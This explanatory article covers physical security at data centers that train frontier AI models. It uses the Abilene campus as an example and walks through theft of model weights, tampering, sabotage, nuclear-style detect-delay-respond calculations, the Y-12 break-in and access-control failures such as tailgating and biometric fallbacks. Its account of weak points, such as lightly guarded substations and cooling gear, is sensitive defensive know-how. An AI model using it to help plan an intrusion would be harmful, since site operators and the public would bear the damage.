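# Physical security of data centers that train frontier AI models

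## What a training site contains and what attackers want from it

Physical security for a data center that trains frontier AI models means keeping people, vehicles and aircraft from harming the site or taking what it holds, and noticing in time when someone tries. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Companies train these models on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips housed in a few very large buildings. A training site is a data center or campus that does this work. Protecting one involves fences, guards and locks, as well as vetting staff, checking deliveries and defending the power supply. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment. It leaves out most of physical security but lists the other areas a full security plan must cover: the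 perimeter, the building, the equipment that runs power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel.

### A campus in Abilene, Texas

One of the largest training sites is outside Abilene, in west Texas. The data center developer Crusoe built it, and the AI developer OpenAI uses it as part of the Stargate program. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group's public directory of AI data centers, puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion and the IT power, meaning the most that the computing equipment alone can draw, at 824 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In November 2026, Epoch AI knew of only two sites with more IT power: Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, and a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037.

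These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Oracle, the cloud provider that owns the Abilene chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch inferred the completion of the last two from how long the earlier ones took.

The campus covers roughly 1,000 acres (4 square kilometers), according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). If it were square, its boundary would be about 8 kilometers long. An operator, the company that runs the building day to day, puts up fencing, gates, cameras and bollards (posts that stop vehicles) along this kind of boundary. Kleyman (2026), in *The New Front Line*, an article for the data center association AFCOM, calls these measures only the outer shell.

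The equipment that powers and cools the chips stands inside the site's boundary but outside the buildings. Abilene has a 200-megawatt substation and a 1-gigawatt substation, which bring in power from the grid, and ten gas turbines beside the second building. Rows of chillers, refrigeration units with 24 fans each, surround the halls and cool a closed loop of water that flows to the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts identify AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling units, generators and substations, then fill in details from public permit files, some of which include blueprints. A defender therefore has to assume that an attacker already knows the layout of this equipment.

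When work on the last six buildings began, Crusoe (2025) announced that all eight would have about 4 million square feet (370,000 square meters) of floor space, and that each could hold up to 50,000 Nvidia AI chips on a single network. The site could therefore hold up to 400,000 chips. Crusoe's power figure of 1.2 gigawatts is higher than Epoch's because it includes cooling and other overheads. A state filing for the second building describes four data halls (the rooms that hold the computers) and an administrative office.

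The computers sit in racks, tall cabinets that each hold 72 AI chips in the current Nvidia design, so a full building needs about 700 of them. The racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors used in older data centers, Fortune (2026) reported. This helps defenders slightly because a slab leaves no hollow space under the machines. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack with Nvidia's GB300 chips costs about $4 million and one with their successor, Vera Rubin, about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Analysts at Bernstein expect the newer rack to cost $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At $4 million each, 700 racks cost $2.8 billion for one building. Epoch's cost model, which assigns about two thirds of a site's capital cost to computing hardware,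 gives nearly the same figure.

Cables from the racks run to network rooms, where switches connect the halls to one another and to outside networks. OpenAI says the fiber-optic cable at Abilene could circle the Earth 16 times. Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of an AI data center into four zones by function. Training happens in the computing zone, and the storage zone holds the data and the models. Users and data enter and leave through the access zone, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone. Staff watch the building's power, cooling, alarms and cameras from a control room. An intruder who reached the management zone or the control room could affect every hall without entering any of them.

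### Model weights

The most valuable asset on a training site is the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organization, explains why a thief would choose them over anything else. To build a comparable model, a rival needs chips, training data and engineering knowledge; RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only modest computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights file itself may reveal it. A thief can also remove the safeguards that the developer built in.

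The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that a copy that large is also harder to send over a network undetected. Size is less of an obstacle for someone inside the building, because a single commercial storage drive holds several terabytes and fits in a pocket. This is one reason physical access to a training site matters as well as network security.

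As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Defenders therefore have little public evidence of how a physical theft would happen, and reason mostly from what one would require and from other industries.

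### Theft, tampering and sabotage

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national security program, lists the dangers as "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". Each aim leads an attacker to a different part of the site.

Thieves may want the model's weights or the hardware. During training, the weights are in the chips' memory and the system frequently saves copies to storage, so the data halls, storage systems and network rooms all need protection. Fortune puts the price of a single chip at $25,000 to $40,000, so the storeroom for spare parts and the loading dock are also targets.

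Some attackers want to tamper with a site rather than steal from it, and hope that nobody will notice. They may alter a chip, a cable or the software that controls a machine so that it later leaks data or accepts their commands. They may also target the training data. Guo and Tomlinson count data poisoning, the planting of false or harmful examples, among the major threats to AI data centers. IAPS points out that an adversary can alter cables, cooling gear or power systems before anyone installs them, so the altered equipment arrives in an ordinary delivery. A stock count that would reveal a missing chip won't detect an altered one, so the defense against tampering depends on inspection and on knowing who has handled each item.

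For sabotage, the power and cooling equipment outside matters more than the computers inside. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in these data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Operators therefore already need software that saves progress and works around broken parts, but that software cannot make up for the loss of a substation or the chillers. Repairs could also be slow, because China makes most of the generators, transformers and similar components and might withhold replacements in a crisis, according to a report on American sites covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

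Much of the writing on AI security focuses on theft. RAND's 2024 study lists physical attacks but does not cover the integrity or availability of models, so a site could follow its advice closely and still have an exposed substation.

### The people on site

A training site has thousands of workers at the height of construction. Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 a day at Abilene. Oracle put the totals at 9,000 construction jobs and about 1,000 long-term jobs, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026).

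Construction continues after the first chips start running. At Abilene, two buildings were running by the end of 2025 while crews were still finishing the other six. Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads* reports that Crusoe is preparing a 900-megawatt campus next door for Microsoft, whose first building should receive power in mid-2027. The New Carlisle campus has 18 buildings in operation, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects 14 more in 2028. For years, thousands of people from dozens of subcontractors may therefore work within sight of halls that hold finished models.

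The live buildings have less traffic, but it is constant. Technicians replace failed parts, guards patrol, and cleaners need access to many of the same rooms. Engineers from the chip vendors come to install or repair machines that the operator's own staff may not fully understand. Drivers deliver equipment all day. When a site is in a hurry, people depart from routine. *La febbre per il data center più grande del mondo* (Molinari, 2026) describes a truck driver who arrived at Abilene with electrical components and was told that the site was short of staff and he would have to unload the truck himself. A falling chain injured him, and he has sued two contractors. His complaint is about safety, but a site that gives visitors jobs on the spot will also have trouble tracking who was where.

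Any of these people could become an insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it or whom others exploit. In AFCOM's 2026 industry survey, which Kleyman summarizes, 61% of respondents put human threats, from inside or outside, among their top concerns, narrowly more than the 58% who named ransomware. Human threats had not ranked highest in the previous ten years. The survey also found that 84% had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, and stricter vetting of vendors and contractors was among the most common changes.

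### Who owns the building and who owns the machines

The company that trains a model often does not control who enters the data center. It does have that control at a site of its own, such as Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, where it owns the buildings and the chips and sets the rules for both.

The Abilene site has eight leased buildings. The project is a joint venture of Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build*. Oracle has a 15-year lease and owns the chips, and OpenAI runs its models on them. Published accounts disagree about who operates the site. AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout* names Crusoe, Tom's Hardware names Oracle, and Epoch treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility. Most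 likely, Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle runs the computers. Two contracts would then separate OpenAI, whose weights are at stake, from the site's guards.

Colocation means renting space and power in another company's building for one's own machines. Several customers usually share the building, so the landlord controls the outer doors and each tenant locks its own area, often a wire cage. Scripps News' *Inside the secretive data centers powering the AI boom* reports that its journalists had to pass a single-file turnstile, several card readers and a biometric check at a Digital Realty building in Dallas.

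A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area where a cloud provider rents out computing. Customers bring no machines and normally never see the building. Large AI developers tend instead to use a whole campus that the provider owns and no other customer shares. New Carlisle works this way, with Amazon's chips and Anthropic's models. The owner can be a competitor of the customer. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and used by Anthropic. Contracts divide security duties case by case, and that division is often secret, as is who rents what at a given site.

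### Layered protection

The basic design is the same whoever is in charge. Layered protection arranges a site in rings, each of which must detect or slow an intruder the previous one missed. Someone who climbs the fence unseen still has to cross a yard under cameras, get through the wall or door of a building, enter a hall, and get into a locked rack. Kleyman describes the purpose as keeping an intruder who breaches the perimeter out of the building, and one who breaches the building out of the critical rooms.

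Several rings of security protect a site better than one, partly because their failure rates can multiply. Suppose there are three rings and each misses one intruder in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance of passing all three unnoticed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if one badge opens the gate, the building and the hall, the failures are not independent. A person with a stolen badge passes all three rings as easily as one, and the real figure is closer to one in ten. The same goes for a technician with a genuine badge and bad intentions. Inner rings add protection against such people only if they check something new, such as a fingerprint, a work order for that day or the presence of a colleague.

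Rings also protect some targets better than others. The weights are at the center, behind every barrier, while the substations and chillers are in the yard with perhaps a single fence around them. A saboteur therefore has fewer rings to cross than a thief, and an attacker from the air may have none. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes how drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026.

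## Perimeter surveillance and timely response, a method taken from nuclear sites

Fences and walls slow intruders but seldom keep them out. They help only if someone notices the intrusion and enough responders arrive before the intruder finishes. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center that designs security for nuclear weapons sites, worked out how to calculate whether a site can detect an intruder and respond in time. The calculation works for any building with something valuable inside, including a data center.

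### Detect, delay, respond

*Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1976) is guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US civilian nuclear plants. It describes a requirement that certain plants handling highly enriched uranium or plutonium monitor the strip of land around their perimeter barrier, so that armed staff could begin responding as soon as someone broke through.

A year later, *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced a way to test a design against that goal. The method, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, gives the probability that responders will arrive in time to interrupt a particular series of an adversary's actions. An analyst could run it on a hand-held programmable calculator. Sandia Laboratories, as the center was then called, also developed a design process in which engineers described the facility, compared combinations of equipment, and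 then weighed extra equipment against extra responders.

Mary Lynn Garcia, a senior member of Sandia's technical staff, turned this work into a textbook, *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2001). It starts with the threat and the targets, goes on to sensors, barriers and responders, and ends with EASI and risk. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) condensed the method for companies planning new reactors. The method is still in use, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), another weapons laboratory, designs and scores protection systems by the same three variables of detection, delay and response.

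Detection begins when a sensor or a person picks up something unusual, and is complete only when someone has checked the alarm and judged it genuine. Delay is the time an intruder needs to get past barriers and locks. Response covers interruption, when enough responders reach the right place to stop the intruder's progress, and neutralization, when they kill, capture, or drive off the intruder.

The list deliberately omits deterrence. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports Garcia's argument that deterrence has little value for securing an asset. Whitehead and colleagues exclude it because it is nearly impossible to measure. A site that has never had an intruder may have deterred them all or may just have been lucky.

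In this method, the delay a barrier causes is useful only after the intruder has been detected. Suppose a wall takes ten minutes to break through. If a sensor on its outer face raises the alarm at the first blow, the guards have ten minutes to arrive before the intruder gets through. If the only sensor is in the room behind the wall, the guards set off when the intruder is already inside, so the wall gives them no extra time, though it costs the same. Whitehead and colleagues therefore advise against installing barriers without sensors. They add that barriers close to the target are usually the most cost-effective.

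### What stands on the boundary

A typical high-security perimeter has two 8-foot (2.4-meter) chain-link fences about 30 feet (9 meters) apart with graded ground between them, according to *Physical Protection Systems* by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of the US Congress. This clear zone has no cover for an intruder and no plants to set off the sensors, and the inner fence keeps the intruder in view for a few more seconds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft revision of the 1976 guidance, recommends treating the soil so that nothing grows, routing people and vehicles elsewhere, and dividing the boundary into separately alarmed zones at most 100 meters long, about as far as one person standing at the end of a zone can watch.

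Chain-link fences don't stop trucks. Hoffman's *Data Center Security*, a white paper from an architecture firm, lists ditches, earth banks, impact-rated fences, steel cables and bollards as ways to stop them. Keeping vehicles out also slows attackers, since a runner needs about 40 seconds to cross 200 meters of open yard and a car needs about 10. It also keeps them from using a car to carry heavier tools. Vehicle barriers force attackers onto predictable routes, according to *PPS Design* (2025), the National Nuclear Security Administration's training slides on protecting research reactors.

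The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes several kinds of perimeter sensor, and each has its own harmless causes of alarm:

| Sensor | How it works | Common causes of nuisance alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | A receiver registers disturbances in a wide beam sent along the zone | Moving bushes, water, wet debris |
| Buried cable | Two cables create an electromagnetic field above the ground, which a moving body disturbs | Foliage, rippling water, passing vehicles |
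| Active infrared | A person breaks one of several invisible beams between two posts | Fog, snow, sunshine on the receiver |
| Fence vibration or strain | A device on the fence registers climbing or cutting | Wind, hail, blown trash |

The commission accepts fence vibration sensors only as a supplement to another kind of sensor. It prefers sensors that cover a volume of space, such as microwave sensors, because they are generally harder to defeat than ones that cover a thin plane. It warns that large transformers and power distribution equipment can disturb buried-cable sensors. This interference matters more at a training site with its own substations than at most places.

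Other equipment monitors the area outside the fence. Ground radar sweeps open land and plots anything that moves. Thermal cameras form an image from heat, so they work in darkness. Video analytics software can distinguish a person from a deer in the camera images and alert staff only to the person. Whitehead and colleagues suggest considering such detection beyond the fence because it gives staff more time to respond. This helps only if staff act on what they see, but someone walking along a public road beside the fence has done nothing wrong yet.

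Official guidance has been slow to cover these tools. In its *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged the version before the 2023 draft technically out of date, partly because it did not account for new technologies.

### Checking alarms, and the cost of nuisance alarms

When a sensor in, say, zone 43 sets off an alarm, the operator in the control room has to find out what disturbed it. The usual means are cameras, guards in towers, or an officer sent to the zone, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*. Cameras are quickest, but a person can cross a 9-meter strip before the operator has turned to the screen. Good systems therefore save the pictures from just before, during and after the alarm and play them back immediately. This works only if a camera is already pointing at the zone, so nuclear sites rely on fixed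 cameras and use steerable ones as extras.

Most alarms have a harmless cause. In a 2017 technical report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes nuisance alarms, which outside sources such as animals and weather set off, from false alarms, which the equipment itself generates because of poor design, bad maintenance or a failed part. Operators can reduce both by making sensors less sensitive, but the sensors will then miss more people. The goals in the commission's 2023 draft are for a perimeter to detect anyone weighing 35 kilograms or more, whether walking, running, jumping, rolling or crawling, and for each zone to have at most one nuisance alarm and one false alarm a day.

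Even one nuisance alarm per zone per day adds up at a large training site. An 8-kilometer boundary like Abilene's has 80 zones of 100 meters, so staff would get 80 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 18 minutes. If every zone also produced its full allowance of false alarms, the interval would be nine minutes. The nuisance alarms alone would total 29,200 a year. Quite possibly no real intruder would appear in that time, in which case an operator could dismiss every alarm without looking and be right.

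One remedy is to put two different sensors in each zone and raise an alarm only if both react within a set time. If their nuisance alarms are unrelated and fairly rare, Whitehead and colleagues give the combined rate as

NAR(both) = (T / 60) × NAR₁ × NAR₂

where T is the time window in minutes and NAR₁ and NAR₂ are each sensor's nuisance alarms per hour. Take two poor sensors that each produce one nuisance alarm an hour, and a window of half a minute. The pair produces 1/120 of an alarm an hour, or one every five days. Across 80 zones that makes 16 a day, against 3,840 if each sensor raised the alarm by itself.

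Requiring both sensors to react also means missing more intruders. If each sensor independently catches 90% of crossings, both react to only 81%. Raising the alarm when either one reacts would catch 99%, but would also produce the 3,840 alarms. The formula also fails when one cause affects both sensors, as a storm might, so designers pair sensors that respond to different things. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of pairing a ground vibration sensor with one that detects changes in an electric field.

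Measuring detection also takes work. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft, testing should show with 95% confidence that a zone detects at least 90% of crossings. A tester crosses the zone's most vulnerable stretch 30 times in various ways, and the sensors must detect every crossing. A zone that detected only 90% of crossings would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing, so a perfect score is good evidence that the true rate is higher. If the sensors miss one crossing and the equipment proves sound, the tester makes ten more, and the zone passes if the sensors detect 39 of the 40. The commission recommends running the full test at least twice a year, which for 80 zones means at least 4,800 crossings a year. It also accepts a program of fewer but demanding tests, with one per zone each week.

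### Calculating whether responders arrive in time

Whitehead and colleagues prefer to score a site by timely detection, which counts only the sensors that an intruder meets while there is still time to respond. They reject comparing the total delay with the response time, because this doesn't account for whether anyone raised the alarm. They also reject adding up the chances of detection, because this includes alarms that come too late to matter.

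The dividing line is the critical detection point, the last point on the intruder's path where the remaining delay still exceeds the response time. The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that at least one layer up to that point detects the intruder:

P_I = 1 − (1 − P_D1) × (1 − P_D2) × … × (1 − P_Dk)

Each P_D is the probability of detection at one layer, including the check by a person. Layer k is the last layer up to the critical detection point. The formula assumes the layers fail independently.

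Here is a hypothetical path into a data hall. Any detection happens at the start of a step, so the intruder still needs the full time for that step.

| Step | Time needed | P_D | Time left when the step starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence | 10 s | 0.9 | 400 s |
| Cross open ground | 30 s | 0 | 390 s |
| Get through the outer door | 60 s | 0.9 | 360 s |
| Get through the inner barrier | 120 s | 0.8 | 300 s |
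| Carry out the theft or sabotage | 180 s | 0 | 180 s |

Suppose responders need 300 seconds. An alarm at the outer door leaves 360 seconds, which is enough. An alarm at the inner barrier leaves exactly 300, so the responders arrive just as the intruder finishes, too late for that sensor to count. The critical detection point is therefore the outer door, and P_I = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99.

If responders need 390 seconds, only an alarm at the fence comes early enough, and P_I drops to 0.90. If they need 900 seconds, P_I is 0. In all three cases, the same sensors detect the intruder with a combined probability of 0.998. With the 900-second response, the site would record the attack but not stop it, and more cameras would not help. Bringing P_I back to 0.99 would require faster responders or more than 540 seconds of extra delay from the outer door inward. ICD 705, the set of US rules for rooms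 that hold sensitive intelligence, limits alarm response times for the same reason.

An intruder can choose among many paths, so a site is only as secure as the path with the lowest P_I. An intruder who targets the cooling equipment in the yard instead of the data hall crosses the same fence and open ground, then spends the same 180 seconds on the task, for a total of 220 seconds. With a 300-second response, P_I is 0.99 for the hall and 0 for the yard, although the same fence and guards protect both.

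Arriving in time is not the same as winning. P_N, the probability of neutralization, is the chance that responders who do arrive in time stop the attack. Multiplying the two gives the system's overall effectiveness:

P_E = P_I × P_N

Whitehead and colleagues illustrate P_N, the probability that guards stop an intruder they have interrupted, with a guard and an intruder who shoot at the same moment, each with a 50% chance of killing the other. If both miss, they shoot again. The exchange is equally likely to end with the intruder dead, the guard dead, or both dead. Two of these outcomes stop the intruder, so P_N is two thirds. If the probability of interruption, P_I, is 0.99, the overall probability of stopping the intruder, P_E, is 0.99 × 2/3, or 0.66. A guard who is ordered only to watch and call the police does not interrupt the intruder, so at a site with only such guards, the response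 time is the time the police take to arrive.

### What the calculation leaves out

The path in the table starts outside the fence. An insider may start anywhere on it, as Whitehead and colleagues note, so the detection figures for the layers before that point don't apply. A coworker in the room may notice what the insider is doing, but needs a reliable way to raise the alarm.

Deception causes a similar problem. A visitor with convincing false papers walks through the gate, and the sensors register an ordinary arrival. Each door delays the visitor only as long as its lock takes to open. Analysts can model this by replacing the sensors' detection probabilities with the probability that a gate check catches an impostor, but that depends on the people at the gate and is much harder to test than a microwave beam.

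Path analysis does not apply to an attacker who never crosses the fence. The gunmen who attacked the Metcalf substation in California in 2013 damaged it by firing from outside the fence. A drone does cross the fence, but it takes seconds to cover a yard that would take a runner a minute, leaving less time to respond.

The numbers may be little better than guesses. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson say that analysts have traditionally added up the times for each task with little regard to uncertainty or to how people slow down over a long sequence. Small errors can matter a lot. In the 390-second case above, responders beat the intruder by 10 seconds. If their response time averages 390 seconds but typically varies by a minute either way, they will be late almost half the time, and P_I is about 0.5 instead of 0.9. EASI accounts for this variation by using an average and a spread for each time.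 It also includes the chance that the alarm message reaches the responders, as *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's book, explains.

Estimates of P_N are even weaker. Whitehead and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard method for calculating it, and that sites run too few mock attacks to give statistical confidence. A P_E of 0.66 is therefore best used to compare designs, such as a stronger door versus a second patrol, not to predict that two in three attacks will fail.

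### The break-in at Y-12

The best-documented failure of a perimeter like this was at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. Y-12 had fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on July 28 that year, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, reached the building that stores most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They were there for about 20 minutes before a single guard came to investigate, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

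The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that the guards knew at once that sensors had set off several alarms around the building, but failed to check them properly. One officer, in a post right beside the point of entry, searched with a steerable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders even though the camera showed them breaching the barriers. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. By the time a guard saw the three intruders in person, they had cut through three fences. When they hammered on the wall of the building, officers took them for maintenance workers, who often came at night without warning.

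A fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of order for about six months. Y-12 did not class cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait, and guards were supposed to check alarms in person until then. A senior official told the inspectors that too much reliance on such substitute measures, combined with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. Nobody told officers at the start of a shift which equipment was down. Routine tests confirmed that devices were sending a signal but not that all their features worked. One feature that was broken would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone if it had worked. Managers had also dropped a planned delay barrier during construction. Officials disagreed about whether the reason was money or confidence in the building.

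None of this had shown up in Y-12's scores. Quarterly reports were positive, and a government assessment two months earlier had rated the site's systems as highly likely to detect intruders. That assessment covered the alarm system but not the people who had to act on it. If sensors catch 90% of intruders but operators recognize only half of those alarms as genuine, the true P_D is 0.45.

After the break-in, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. The department's Office of Inspector General confirmed in its *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) that the test and its answers had leaked in advance.

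### How data center perimeters compare

Much of the equipment is the same as at nuclear sites. Hoffman recommends a data center perimeter with an 8-foot fence, vehicle barriers, a guard booth, thermal or infrared cameras with automatic alerts, and ground sensors that pick up vibration. Hoffman also advises keeping plants near the fence very low to avoid false detections, which creates a small version of the nuclear clear zone.

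The differences are in how the parts fit together. Hoffman describes one fence, so an intruder who gets over it is already in the yard when the operator starts to check the alarm. The white paper's stated aim is to "deter, detect, and respond", which replaces delay with deterrence, a measure Garcia discounts. Hoffman lists emergency response time as a factor in choosing a site but does not connect it to how long the doors and walls should delay an intruder. Without that connection, a designer can't locate the critical detection point or know which sensors would detect an intruder early enough to be useful.

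Response is probably where data centers fall furthest short of nuclear sites. In Whitehead and colleagues' sample timetable for a nuclear site, a five-person special response team arrives after 180 seconds and the local police after 30 minutes. A data center that relies on the police has only the 30-minute response. For the invented data hall to reach a P_I of 0.99 with that response, the outer door and everything behind it would have to delay an intruder 24 minutes longer than they do now.

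The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gives nuclear plants an official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The operator of a training site usually has to decide for itself which attackers to plan for, and it may not control all of the defenses. At Y-12, one contractor maintained the sensors and another employed the guards, and the inspector general blamed this split for confused priorities. A leased campus such as Abilene, where separate companies handle the buildings, the chips and the models, could easily have the same problem.

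Money is less of an obstacle. Whitehead and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a guard cost $175,000 a year, so staffing ten posts in three shifts would take 30 guards and cost $5.25 million a year. That is less than 0.02% of Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's construction cost. Even Y-12's entire security budget for 2012 would be only about 0.5% of that estimate.

Unlike staff at a uranium store, staff at a training site could cut a hall's outside network connections or shut down its machines within seconds of confirming an intrusion, long before any guard arrives. This could stop some thefts of model weights, but would not protect an electrical transformer. It would also interrupt a training run, so with a nuisance alarm every 18 minutes, no operator could let the sensors trigger it automatically.

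## Controlling who and what enters and leaves a data center

Perimeter sensors detect intruders, but most people who get near the machines are authorized to be on the site. They come through the gate with a badge, bring in new parts and take out broken ones. Since the 2000s, commercial data centers have built up a series of checks on these people and the parts they move, and the largest cloud providers describe theirs on public web pages.

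### A technician's way in

At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a technician who has to replace a network switch in one hall first applies for access, gives a business reason and names the layer of the building where the work is. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, the approval covers only that layer and lapses after the requested time, even if the technician still works for Amazon. AWS sends employees with no ongoing need to be in a data center through the visitor process. These rules follow the principle of least privilege, which gives everyone only the access their job requires.

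Expiry dates on access permissions are useful because people forget to cancel permissions that are no longer needed. Microsoft uses expiry dates and also reviews its access lists every quarter. Suppose 100 contractors finish work each month and nobody reports it. With quarterly reviews alone, up to 300 of them could still have working badges by the next review, but none would if every badge expired with its work order.

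At the gate, a guard or a card reader checks the technician against the day's approvals. The check at the building door must establish that the badge belongs to the person carrying it. In October 2006, thieves stole equipment from the main data center of the internet provider Easynet. Nobody challenged them because they apparently had valid swipe cards, according to Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007). Providers therefore ask for a second factor, such as a PIN or a fingerprint or iris scan. Microsoft requires a biometric check just inside the building and another two-factor check at its most sensitive areas.

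### How biometric readers fail

A biometric reader compares a new scan with one on file and scores their similarity. If the score is above a set threshold, the door opens. A false accept happens when an impostor scores above the threshold, and a false reject happens when the right person scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

Suppose a biometric reader falsely accepts 1 impostor in 10,000 and falsely rejects 1 genuine user in 100. If 1,000 workers each pass four such readers a day, the readers will reject genuine users 40 times a day. Allowing a second try would cut that to 0.4 times a day if the errors were independent, and would double an impostor's chance to 2 in 10,000. The errors are not fully independent, because someone with a cut finger will probably fail twice.

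The figure of 1 in 10,000 also holds only if the scanner compares the impostor's scan with a single record, the badge owner's. If the door had no badge reader and the scanner searched all 1,000 workers' records for a match, an impostor's chance of matching at least one would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. Reading the badge first is therefore much safer. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes this order at Google, where people swipe a badge before having their eyes scanned.

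Every site also needs a procedure for people whom the readers wrongly reject, and an impostor can try to use it. Oracle's *Access Control*, a set of requirements for sites that host the company's equipment, lists badge plus biometric as the preferred method and allows badge plus PIN only as a temporary fallback. While the fallback is in use, a thief with a stolen badge and its PIN will get through. A guard who deals with 40 genuine workers a day at a faulty reader will also tend to assume the next person is genuine.

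### Tailgating and fire exits

These checks don't stop a second person from walking in behind the technician, which is known as tailgating. An alarm that sounds when a door stays open too long catches some tailgaters, but someone who follows closely barely keeps the door open longer than usual. An access control vestibule, or mantrap, has two interlocked doors and lets one person through at a time. The inner door opens only after the outer one has closed and the person inside has passed the check. Google uses a tubular version that it calls a circle lock. Google also applies a similar rule to vehicles, requiring a gate to close before the next driver can swipe a badge.

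Vestibules are slow. If each person takes 15 seconds, a shift of 300 needs 75 minutes to get through one vestibule, or 15 minutes if split among five. Staff at a site with too few vestibules will be tempted to open an ordinary door at busy times.

Fire exits are harder to control because people inside must be able to leave at once. The Government of Ontario's *Physical Security Requirements for Data Centres* (2015), a standard for the Canadian province's own facilities, puts life safety ahead of security when the two conflict. It requires emergency exits to trigger a monitored alarm when anyone opens them. Staff habits can undermine this control. In *Dateline Ashburn*, Marx (2025) cites Andrew Barratt of the security firm Coalfire, who tests data centers by trying to get in. Barratt has seen new buildings with impressive equipment at the front while staff smoked outside the fire escape, where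 a stranger could have joined them and walked in.

### In the hall

At Microsoft's data centers, technicians pass through a full-body metal detector before entering the hall and may bring in only approved devices. Cameras watch the front and back of every rack. Keys may not leave the site and are kept in an electronic cabinet that opens only with a security officer's badge and PIN. If someone loses a key, Microsoft may change the lock on one rack or every lock in the facility.

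Anyone who gets onto the floor of an ordinary data hall can touch any machine. Google (2024) plans for an attacker who has legitimate access to the floor. It removes or disables unneeded ports, encrypts stored data, and in some cases puts racks in locked enclosures with alarms. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that someone has opened a machine, the system can wipe sensitive data from the machines at risk, cut the rack off from the network and move its work elsewhere.

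Such a response is easier to automate than shutting down a whole hall, because a mistake affects only one rack. It can still interrupt a training run, though the operator's software for handling broken parts would limit the damage.

### Visitors, guards and impostors

Visitors, such as engineers from a chip vendor, have no standing permission to enter. Microsoft requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get management's approval before they arrive. On arrival they show identification and get a badge that opens no doors, so they need an escort to move around. Unreturned badges expire within 24 hours.

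Ontario's rules make one employee accountable for each visitor. That employee must come to reception to approve the visitor in person, and may not leave them alone in a server area. Staff must check a contractor's work order before letting them past reception, and must turn away contractors who arrive without a prior arrangement. An escort also needs to know enough about the job to notice when a visitor opens the wrong machine, which a guard with no technical training might miss.

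In *Insecure Servers*, Chicago journalist Michael Miner (2007) describes lax access control at a colocation center run by the hosting company C I Host, which he visited with one of its clients. The guard checked the client's identification, ignored Miner, let both into the server room and went back to his office. Most clients' servers stood on open racks.

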